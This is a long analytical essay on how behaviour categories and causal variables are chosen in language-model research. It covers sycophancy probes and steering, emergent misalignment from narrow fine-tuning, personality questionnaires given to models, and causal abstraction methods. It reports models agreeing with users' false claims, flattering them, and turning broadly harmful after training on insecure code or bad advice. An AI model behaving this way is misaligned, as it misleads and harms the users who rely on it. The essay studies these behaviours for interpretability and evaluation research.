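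Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a pattern predicts the category of new images, it is as legitimate for a classifier to use as ears or a tail, however strange it looks to people. Two later papers narrow this claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers, which would make them less foreign than they seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not real features in that sense.

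That dispute is about whether a feature carries information about cats and dogs. A feature can explain a classifier's answer as long as changing the feature changes the answer, so even a blind spot in one set of weights is a cause. But a blind spot is less stable than a pattern in the data, because retraining the network may remove the blind spot, while the pattern is likely to reappear in the next network.

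Whether benchmark format is an artifact also depends on the claim. It is an artifact if the claim is that a model recognizes tests. But suppose a model refuses more often whenever a request comes with four lettered options. Its test results will then mislead a company whose customers never write that way, whether or not the model has any notion of a test. To fix the problem, the company would need to know which difference caused the extra refusals. Rewriting the test questions as ordinary messages would help, but adding a note that the conversation is real might do nothing.

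Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This seems too strong if explanations can be incomplete. "The picture shows a dog" can be a good explanation of a classifier's usual answers, just as a coarse variable can be adequate while losing some information. It fails for images altered so that the classifier's answer changes but the visible animal doesn't. Even without a word for the pattern responsible, an engineer could detect or remove it with a program that computes it.

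## Whether behavior labels match the model's distinctions

Experimenters group a model's replies as well as its prompts, and a poor grouping of either can hide a cause. A behavior category is a label, such as "refusal" or "sycophancy", for many different replies treated as the same behavior. The example with three possible replies showed that grouping replies differently can change the causal partition of the prompts. Many common broad labels cover replies that may have separate causes.

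### One label for two behaviors

People call a model sycophantic if it agrees with a user's false claims or flatters the user. Suppose the example model does both, at invented rates. It still repeats the wrong sum at a rate of 0.8 when the belief is the user's own and 0.1 otherwise, and it praises the user at a rate of 0.6 when the user claims to be a professor and 0.1 otherwise. For any given prompt, the two behaviors are independent. A researcher who counts a reply as sycophantic if it does either gets the rates in the last column.

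| Prompt | Repeats the wrong sum | Praises the user | Does either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own belief, professor | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Own belief, not a professor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Someone else's belief, professor | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Someone else's belief, not a professor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

Who holds the belief is a proportional cause of repeating the sum, and the professor claim is a proportional cause of praise. Neither is a proportional cause of "sycophancy", because both are needed to predict the last column. If the developers train the model never to praise anyone, its average sycophancy rate falls from 0.64 to 0.45, but it repeats wrong sums as often as before. Someone who saw only the combined score would probably think the model had become more reliable.

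The word "sycophantic" can also build a cause into the outcome. Sycophantic agreement usually means agreement with a *false* claim, so the reply "Yes, 45" is sycophantic if the user said that 17 + 26 = 45 but not if the user said that 17 + 28 = 45. An experimenter who varies whether the user's claim is true will therefore find that true claims never produce sycophantic agreement, whatever the model does. She can avoid this by recording only whether the reply repeats the claim, and treating the claim's truth as one of the possible causes.

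### Agreement and praise inside the network

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, investigated whether agreement and praise come from a single process inside language models. They classified each reply by comparing the model's answer with the user's claim and with the correct answer:

| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
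| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, that is sycophantic agreement. Exaggerated praise such as "You are brilliant" counts as sycophantic praise whether or not the answer is right.

Their nine datasets covered simple arithmetic, the countries that cities belong to, translations of Spanish words, comparisons of numbers, and general true and false claims, with negated versions of some. In each, they varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently. A model may agree with a false claim because it can't answer the question, so they kept only questions the model reliably got right when the user expressed no view. The model had to answer correctly in at least 80 percent of 50 attempts and assign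 the correct answer about 2.7 times the probability of the best alternative.

To look for each behavior inside the network, the team used a difference in means. They recorded the activations at the end of each reply, averaged them over the replies that showed the behavior, and subtracted the average over the replies that did not:

w = mean(h | behavior present) − mean(h | behavior absent)

Here h is the list of activations for one reply at one layer, and w is a direction in the space of possible activations. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

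In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the main model in the study, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. The network there separated agreement from disagreement but barely separated agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. The directions began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity was about 0.07. Their similarity partly recovered from layer 30 onward, perhaps because both kinds of agreement produce similar wording. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

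They then steered the models along each direction. The table gives the average change in the target behavior over all layers and the largest average change in either of the other two behaviors.

| Model | Direction | Change in target behavior (points) | Largest change in another behavior (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
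| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement, at least in Qwen3-30B. The model rarely agreed with false claims before steering, so if the two behaviors shared a mechanism, strengthening praise could have raised that rate substantially.

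The evidence that there are two kinds of *agreement* is weaker. Because of the filter, the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so the team strengthened sycophantic agreement and weakened genuine agreement. A single tendency to agree with users would give much the same results as two separate ones. Strengthening it would increase agreement only with false claims, since agreement with true ones was already at its maximum. Weakening it would reduce agreement only with true claims, since agreement with false ones was already near zero.

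Other tests in the study avoid some of this difficulty. When the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviors before steering, they could still steer the third, so the direction for sycophantic agreement contains something the direction for genuine agreement lacks. They also used a harder set of questions without the filter, on which Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8 percent of replies. Steering with the sycophantic direction moved that figure between 45.3 and 52.7 percent and changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2 points. Neither limit explains these effects, but they are only a few points. In conversations where a user keeps pressing a false assumption, the sycophantic direction made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, while the genuine direction had almost no effect on timing. Yet the two directions had similar effects on how many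 times the model changed its position, increasing the number by 0.14 and 0.10.

### Distinctions that a model can make and distinctions it uses

Finding a direction that separates two labeled behaviors doesn't show that they are different kinds of behavior. The researchers chose the labels and then computed the direction from them. Each layer of a network has thousands of activations, so almost any consistent difference between two sets of texts will give a direction that separates them. For example, some direction would surely separate sycophantic replies about arithmetic from those about cities, but that wouldn't make them two kinds of sycophancy.

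In Vennemeyer and colleagues' study, sycophantic and genuine agreement differ in whether the answer is true. The model can do the arithmetic, so its activations would probably differ after "18 − 12 = 5" and "18 − 12 = 6" whoever asserted them. The unsteered model hardly ever agreed with false claims in these datasets, so it presumably would not have written most of the sycophantic replies itself. The direction for sycophantic agreement might therefore partly mark the presence of an error. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

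Steering partly addresses this objection. If the direction only recorded that the text contained an error, adding it should not make the model agree with more false claims. But a direction that can produce a behavior when added may not produce it in ordinary replies. Testing whether it does also requires removing the direction during ordinary replies and checking whether the behavior goes away.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three modes of sycophancy and tested for them in the open model Gemma-2-9B. The modes are agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval, and agreeing to avoid conflict. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and ran each with a system prompt that either described one of the three personalities or was neutral. Another language model, given only the text, put 57.8 percent of the replies in the right category. It recognized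 72 percent of the approval-seeking replies but only 18.7 percent of the conflict-avoiding ones, slightly worse than guessing among its five categories. Linear probes separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward.

The system prompt stated the personality, so the probes may have been detecting the instruction. To check this, the team wrote scenarios that evoked each mode without a personality prompt, and the probes still reached 96.7 percent at layer 18. But these scenarios necessarily differed in wording, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in that wording.

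Adding a mode's main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the shift in behavior for approval-seeking, 86 percent for warmth and 40 percent for conflict avoidance. But removing the same directions from a run that already had the personality prompt changed very little. The team measured the effect of removal on the model's next-word predictions, subtracted the effect of removing random directions, and divided by the effect of deleting the whole layer's activations. The result did not exceed 0.063 for any mode.

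Jain and colleagues attribute the small effect to redundancy. They suggest that the network stores the mode in several places and can do without any one of them. This is possible, because the three modes share a dominant direction and differ only in smaller components. But the results would also fit a network with a single tendency to agree and three superficial styles. Jain and colleagues plan to test whether steering can turn one mode into another, but they have not yet shown that it can.

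*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides sycophancy by subject matter. In factual sycophancy, the assistant corrects a user's false claim, then gives in when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, the assistant starts out neutral about a strongly held opinion, then adopts it under pressure. The models under study wrote the final replies, so the examples of sycophancy were their own behavior. The researchers then trained a probe on one type and tested it on the other. The scores below are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

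| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on factual, tested on factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on factual, tested on opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained on opinion, tested on opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinion, tested on factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, factual and opinion sycophancy appear to be nearly one behavior, and steering with either direction affected both about equally. In Llama, a direction taken from one type was much less effective on the other. For example, the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 points, compared with only 19 for the factual direction. Treating the types separately also helped to suppress them in Llama. One combined direction could reduce factual sycophancy to 11 percent and opinion sycophancy to 14 percent before too many replies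 became unclassifiable. Two separate directions reduced them to 9 and 7 percent.

Whether factual and opinion sycophancy are the same behavior may depend on the model. Baez and colleagues matched the two types for length, topic and phrasing, but caution that subtle differences probably remain. It would help to add a control that tests transfer between categories nobody considers separate behaviors, such as sycophancy about history and sycophancy about sport. If directions transferred as badly between those as they did between fact and opinion in Llama, the difference between fact and opinion would not be special.

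### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Sycophancy may be one word for behaviors that are separate in the model, whereas emergent misalignment is a case where behaviors that people would list separately change together. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned language models on a narrow set of insecure code examples. The models also began to give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Other teams produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

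A person describing the training data would say that it teaches a model to write insecure code. That describes what the examples have in common, but not everything that the training changed. Later work by Anna Soligo and colleagues helps explain why. They compared a general change, which makes a model misbehave widely, with a narrow one limited to the subject of the training data, and found that the general change is much easier to learn by their measures of efficiency and stability.

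Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which control how large each training step is. They hoped one schedule would produce a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted its narrow training data, the more it misbehaved in general. This fits the claim that the general pattern is easier to learn, though a different training method might still lead a model to learn a narrow one.

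If models develop broad misconduct so readily, they may have a single category that corresponds to "misaligned". Soligo's group found further evidence for this when models trained on different harmful datasets developed very similar internal directions for misalignment. Some researchers describe the change as the model taking on an evil persona.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. For each of 822 questions, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the harmful training data. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model rate how harmful its answers were. Questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about −0.07 before fine-tuning.

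Format also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut misaligned answers by about half on average. The misalignment directions were similar only when the training data had a similar format. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised them to 15.3 percent. If both directions encoded one general category of misalignment, removing either should have reduced misaligned answers.

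Li and colleagues also instructed ordinary models to act evil. These models gave more harmful answers on average than the fine-tuned ones, but their harmfulness had no consistent relation to how far the questions were from the training data. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on a general evil character. However, open-endedness may explain some of the correlation with distance, because questions closer to the three advice datasets were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem. The main reported correlation is from the layer where it was strongest in each case, though the pattern held across many layers.

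Two further results suggest that "harmful training data" is not the right description of the cause either. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers produced broad misalignment, but so did the highest-rated ones, to a lesser degree. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines realignment, in which a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. The speed depended largely on a difference in reply length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

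Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that a category based on the subject of the training data can be too narrow to describe what training does. It is weaker evidence that "misaligned" is the right broader category. If the effect depends on how similar a question is to the training data, a single misalignment rate depends on the mix of questions, just as the measured effect of social pressure depended on the mix of prompts.

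### Questionnaires written for people

Researchers also borrow categories from psychology by giving models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure traits such as neuroticism or willingness to take risks. People tend to answer these questionnaires consistently. For example, someone who agrees with "I worry about things" will usually disagree with "I keep my cool". Psychologists include reversed items like the second one partly to detect acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with everything.

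Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. They assume that a respondent's average answers depend on a trait θ and a bias b toward one end of the scale, whatever the item says. With m as the midpoint of the scale:

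- average answer to ordinary items = θ + b
- average answer to reversed items = 2m − θ + b

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person with θ = 4 and no bias averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. A model with average anxiety (θ = 3) and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both kinds of item. On a questionnaire with no reversed items, both would average 4 and appear anxious.

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Bias therefore accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, where ρ is the correlation between the two averages across many respondents. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people, a share of 9 percent, and +0.68 in models, a share of 84 percent. For all five personality traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of the differences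 between models.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to agree with items regardless of content. Meyer and colleagues later found that some models lean toward agreement on both kinds of item and others toward disagreement. They argue that sycophancy is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should push every model toward agreement.

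Psychologists often check whether a questionnaire measures one thing by testing whether answers to its items rise and fall together. This check is misleading for models. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, the models' answers were more consistent than people's, because a bias toward one end of the scale makes all the answers move together. On balanced questionnaires, the models' consistency fell to about zero, while people's remained well above it. More capable models did better but still didn't match people. The average size of the bias was 0.48 for models with public weights, 0.23 for the ten commercial models, and 0.09 for the average person.

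These results concern differences *between* models, measured with questionnaires written for people. A model might have stable tendencies that such questionnaires can't detect, especially since many items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a body and a social life. But the results do undermine treating a model's score as a measure of its "neuroticism", because the answers that psychologists group under that word for people do not vary together across models.

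### Convergent and discriminant validity

In psychology, a construct is the abstract quality that a test is meant to measure, and a test has construct validity if its results reflect that quality. The two standard checks are for convergent and discriminant validity. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same construct, especially ones that work differently. It has discriminant validity if it does not simply agree with tests of other constructs. For example, a thermometer should agree with other thermometers and not just track the time of day.

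Models' questionnaire scores fail the test of convergence within a single questionnaire when its ordinary and reversed items give different profiles, and they also agree poorly with other measures. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that measured each model's values with a questionnaire and also from its free-text responses to situations. The median correlation between the two was 0.04. The paper also cites work that found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behavior in a donation task.

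Scores for different abilities can also lack discriminant validity, meaning they don't measure distinct things. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined statistical methods that use many benchmark scores to estimate underlying abilities, such as mathematical reasoning. The estimated abilities were often proxies for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so scores labeled "reasoning" and "vocabulary" can rise for the same reason.

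Two measures can correlate, however, without responding to the same interventions. Praise and agreement with false claims might go together across models because some companies train harder than others for user approval. A single sycophancy score would then pass the convergence check, even if the two behaviors responded to different features of a prompt and different corrections. For causal purposes, a stricter check is whether the same interventions move both measures in the same direction and to a similar degree. In the example model, stating the sum as the user's own belief makes the model repeat it more often but leaves praise unchanged, so the two measures fail this check however well they correlate in the logs.

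A measure may also be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models a set of dilemmas about cultural values and varied the role, the topic and other conditions. The models' scores sometimes moved by more than 20 percent of the scale, but their ranking stayed much the same. Someone could use such a ranking to choose the most traditional of several models, but not to predict how often that model would give a traditional answer in a new setting.

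### Categories defined by harm

A reasonable objection to this approach is that people should decide what counts as bad behavior, regardless of how the model is organized internally. Zhang and colleagues deliberately set aside any "particular human-defined notion of harmfulness" to study how training shifts a model's behavior overall. But a patient who takes the wrong dose because a model agreed with them is harmed whichever internal direction was responsible. Similarly, a poison control center has good reason to treat both cyanide and botulinum toxin as poisons, even though they kill in entirely different ways.

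Categories based on harm, such as "the reply endorses a false medical claim," also mean the same thing for every model. If each model's own distinctions fixed the categories, we would have to count one kind of sycophancy in Gemma and two in Llama, given the results of Baez and colleagues. A regulator could not then write one rule for both models, and a company could not tell whether its new model was better than its old one.

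The cost is that a category defined by harm need not have a uniform cause, so an explanation of why a model is "harmful" may be a long list, and a fix for one item on it may not touch the others. Using harm to define a category also doesn't require merging everything harmful into one score. Suppose that in the example model each repeated wrong sum costs the company 10 cents and each piece of excessive praise costs 1 cent:

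| Change to the model | Rate of "sycophancy" (either behavior) | Average cost per message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 4.85 cents |
| It never praises | 0.45 | 4.50 cents |
| It never repeats wrong sums | 0.35 | 0.35 cents |

Ending praise reduces the score by 30 percent but the cost by only 7 percent. The company needs the two rates separately to see this, because the combined score treats a wrong sum and a compliment as equally bad. Kinney and Watson's rule also supports keeping the rates separate, since it merges outcomes only if the agent values them equally.

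It therefore seems best to choose which behaviors to measure, and how much weight to give each, based on harm, and to use experiments to decide how to divide them when looking for causes. If two harmful behaviors respond alike to every intervention tested, a researcher can explain them together. If they respond differently, she should report them separately, even if the law or a company's policy uses one word for both.

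We can't define every category by harm, because people have to judge harm and their judgments depend on circumstances. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not try to separate genuine from sycophantic praise, because praise has no answer key as arithmetic does. Calling a five-year-old brilliant for working out 18 − 12 may be sincere encouragement. To make the praise in their data clearly excessive, they had the user introduce themselves as a mathematics professor. Judgments of harm are also imprecise. Li and colleagues' automatic harmfulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.60 with a person's ratings of the same 200 replies.

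## Matching a simple causal model to a network's internal states

A researcher can use judgments of harm to decide which of a model's behaviors to measure, but not to find which variables explain those behaviors. The network's internal states might help her find them. For the eight prompts, "professor" and "match" together carry the same information as "own belief". If the model's activations contained something equivalent to "own belief" and nothing equivalent to "match", she would have a reason to prefer "own belief" that didn't depend on her vocabulary. She first needs a test for whether a pattern of activations is equivalent to a variable.

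### Causal abstraction

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the same relation holds in both, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it. An obvious method is to compute two variables, whether the objects in the left pair are the same (B₁) and whether those in the right pair are the same (B₂), then answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

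Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain what it takes for a network to implement such a method. The method has to be a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it gives the same results under matching interventions:

τ(state of the network under intervention i) = state of the method under intervention ω(i)

τ maps the network's activations to values of the method's variables, and ω maps interventions on the network to interventions on the method. In the simplest case, each variable in the method has its own set of units in the network, and some units may not belong to any variable.

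Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, which we can limit to 0 and 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

- H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ are the same, H₁ and H₂ are both 0. If they differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. So B₁ is "yes" exactly when H₁ = H₂, and B₂ is "yes" exactly when H₃ = H₄. A second hidden layer, whose units correspond to no variable in the method, combines these results. Writing s for H₁ + H₂ and t for H₃ + H₄, the output is

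Y = max(0, |s − t| − 0.99(s + t))

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". The network has to subtract the 0.99 term, because adding it would give 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly answer "no".

| x₁, x₂ | x₃, x₄ | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
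| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |

Getting the right answers doesn't show that the network uses this method. To test that, researchers perform an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's internal state on one input (the base) with the state it has on another (the source). If the top row is the base and the middle row is the source, copying H₁ and H₂ gives the network a mismatched left pair and a matched right pair, so Y rises to 0.01 and the answer changes to "no". The method gives the same answer if we set B₁ to "no" and leave B₂ at "yes". The network agrees with the method in all 256 combinations of base and source (16 × 16 inputs), so its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the two agree, is 100%.

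The test can also show that a variable is badly chosen. Suppose we hypothesize that H₁ alone represents B₁. With 0, 1, 1, 1 as the base input and 1, 1, 1, 1 as the source, H₁ is 0 in both, so copying it changes nothing and the network still answers "no". If the hypothesis were right, the answer would become "yes", because the left pair matches in the source. Representing B₁ takes both units. B₁ doesn't distinguish the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), since the left pair differs in both. This does no harm because the next layer responds only to the sum of the two units, so B₁ still has a definite effect on the answer.

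### Distributed alignment search

Networks that learn from data are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality, they could not find separate sets of units for B₁ and B₂. They found the variables after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations along different axes.

A rotation helps when a variable depends on a combination of units. Suppose one variable depends on the sum of two activations and another on their difference. The base input gives activations of 3 and 1, and the source gives 0 and 2. If we copy the first activation from the source, we get 0 and 1, whose sum and difference match neither input. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is proportional to the sum and the other to the difference. Copying the sum coordinate from the source and rotating back gives 2 and 0, which have the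 source's sum and the base's difference.

Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation automatically:

1. Choose a variable in the method, a layer of the network, and how many rotated coordinates to assign to the variable.
2. Pick pairs of base and source inputs, and use the method to work out the right answer when the variable takes its source value.
3. Rotate the activations for both inputs, copy the assigned coordinates from source to base, rotate back and let the network finish.
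4. Adjust the rotation until the network's answers match the method's as often as possible, leaving the network's weights alone.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

A rotation is a mild change because it is reversible. If we rotate the activations and rotate them back without changing anything in between, the network behaves the same. The next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, and we can compute the same sums from the rotated activations by rotating the weights. There is still some reason to treat single units as special, since functions like max(0, x) act on them one at a time. But this doesn't imply that rotations are the only changes of description we should allow.

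### If the map can take any form

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, any method that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
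- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state of activations that would lead the network to give it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the method's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. The set of inputs is countable, so only countably many activation states ever occur, and there are far more real numbers than that. The map can therefore write into every coordinate a number that identifies the state. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, so it determines the value of any variable we choose, including B₁.

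An interchange intervention now produces a mixture, in which one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. Such mixtures never occur in normal use, so the map can translate them back into any unused activations. For each mixture, the map-maker picks activations that make the network give the answer the method requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. With 16 inputs, swapping one coordinate can produce 240 different mixtures, and the map needs an entry for each.

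The assumption that different inputs produce different activations is essential, as the small network shows. With inputs of 0 and 1, we could also solve the task by comparing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, because both methods answer "yes" exactly when an even number of inputs are 1. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both set all four units in the first hidden layer to 0, although x₁ equals x₃ only in the first case. No map from these activations can recover whether x₁ equals x₃, so this rival method is not an abstraction of the small network. We can rule out fewer rival methods this way in language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely gives different activations to different inputs, if we ignore rounding.

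They also trained maps of different kinds to see how much the result matters in practice. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations worked well in the early layers of a network and badly in the third. Flexible non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the kind of map. The most flexible map reached over 80 percent accuracy even on a network with random weights.

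The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed method for doing this has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or second name in the sentence is repeated later. Sutter and colleagues tested this on open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, yet the non-linear map reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models of every size.

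An untrained model can't complete these sentences, so this result doesn't follow from the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Here, high interchange accuracy reflects the map more than the network. Because the map is reversible, it has no effect until the researcher swaps something. After a swap, it can turn the mixture into whatever activations make the random network produce the right name.

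For a method that just copies the first object before computing the answer, accuracy stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map, including the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it.

### Recasting the variables

The theorem sharpens a problem that philosophers have discussed since Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the mid-twentieth century. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" swaps the colors. Defining "grue" in terms of green and blue requires mentioning a date, but so does defining "green" in terms of grue and bleen, so the mention of a date does not show that "grue" is the less natural word.

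Frederick Eberhardt extended this problem to causal models in *Green and grue causal variables* (2016). Two sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, and he considered whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help us choose between them. "Match" raises the same problem. We defined it in terms of "own belief" and "professor", but we could instead start with "match" and "professor" and define "own belief" as yes whenever those two agree.

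Geiger and colleagues give an example of a circuit for hierarchical equality. Gate D₁ tests whether the left pair matches, gate D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No gate tests the right pair by itself. But we can define B₂ as "yes" when D₁ and D₂ agree and "no" otherwise, so D₁ and D₂ together contain the same information as B₁ and B₂.

We can distinguish the circuit from the original method with simple interventions. If we flip D₁ and leave the rest alone, the answer stays the same, because the output only copies D₂. If we flip B₁ in the original method, the answer flips too. To imitate setting B₁ to "no" in the new circuit, we would have to both set D₁ to "no" and rewire D₂ so that its value is "yes" when the right pair differs. If this combined change counts as an intervention on one variable, the new circuit implements the original method.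 Otherwise, the circuit seems not to implement it.

Experiments inside the network can distinguish between variables only after someone has decided which operations count as a single intervention. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes how an abstraction of a network carries over when the same network is rewritten in other variables, provided the change of variables is one-to-one. Even when the network and the method are both fixed, there can be more than one map between them, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

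### Explanation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept most of this. They are inclined to count any reversible map as showing that a network implements a method, because a researcher could, at least in principle, use the map to control the network. The proof by Sutter and colleagues can even serve as a recipe for doing so. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We usually also want to know what the system will do with inputs we haven't tested, on a task whose boundaries may be vague, or after more training. A method explains well if it helps us predict these things.

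Their example is a child who succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes on the left and faces on the right. If she compares the items within each pair, she should also succeed with arrows instead of faces, as long as she can tell "up" from "down". If she fails, the earlier test didn't measure the general ability. Predictions about new inputs can also distinguish our two rival methods. With only two symbols, they always give the same answer. But if the left pair is a triangle and a circle and the right pair is two squares, the original method answers "no", because the left pair differs and the right pair matches. The rival compares the triangle with a square and the circle with a square, finds that both pairs differ, and answers "yes".

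The lookup-table maps do badly by this standard. To build one, a researcher must already know the method's answer for every mixture of inputs, so the map can't predict anything she didn't already know. The trained maps also failed at prediction on harder tests. Sutter and colleagues found that their non-linear map worked on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from training.

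A researcher therefore has to decide how new the test cases should be, which is again a choice of variables. If she had varied only the sentences, she would have called the map successful, because she would not have treated "which names appear" as a variable. Geiger and colleagues would probably accept this, since they say that good explanations suit the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them. But this means prediction can't replace judgment about which differences between inputs matter.

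Predicting outputs also can't distinguish two methods that give the same answer to every possible input, so we would have to test their internal steps. Further training might distinguish them, because a network that computes an intermediate result could more easily learn a new task that needs that result. This is my extrapolation from Geiger and colleagues' point about training, and it would take an experiment to confirm it.

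On their view, an explanation can be better than a rival that fits the network more closely. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality except that it treats one pair of different shapes as the same. A method with a special exception for that pair would match the network perfectly. The simpler method without the exception lets us say that the network made an *error*, and it may also predict the network's behavior better if further training removes the mistake. This resembles the case for ignoring the professor's effect of 0.03, but here the simpler explanation has advantages besides brevity.

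### The case for linear maps

Another way to get around the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A lookup table is highly non-linear. Geiger and colleagues suggest that later parts of the network can easily use information that a linear map can extract, since each layer starts with weighted sums. They cite work that found linear representations of sentiment, arithmetic and truthfulness in language models, and they know of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map.

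The experiments on Pythia models are also evidence for using linear maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the naming task at around training step 3,000. A large non-linear map gave nearly perfect results at every stage, including before training. The linear map's accuracy followed the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training, as we'd expect from a measure of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this supports linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may supply some of the answer.

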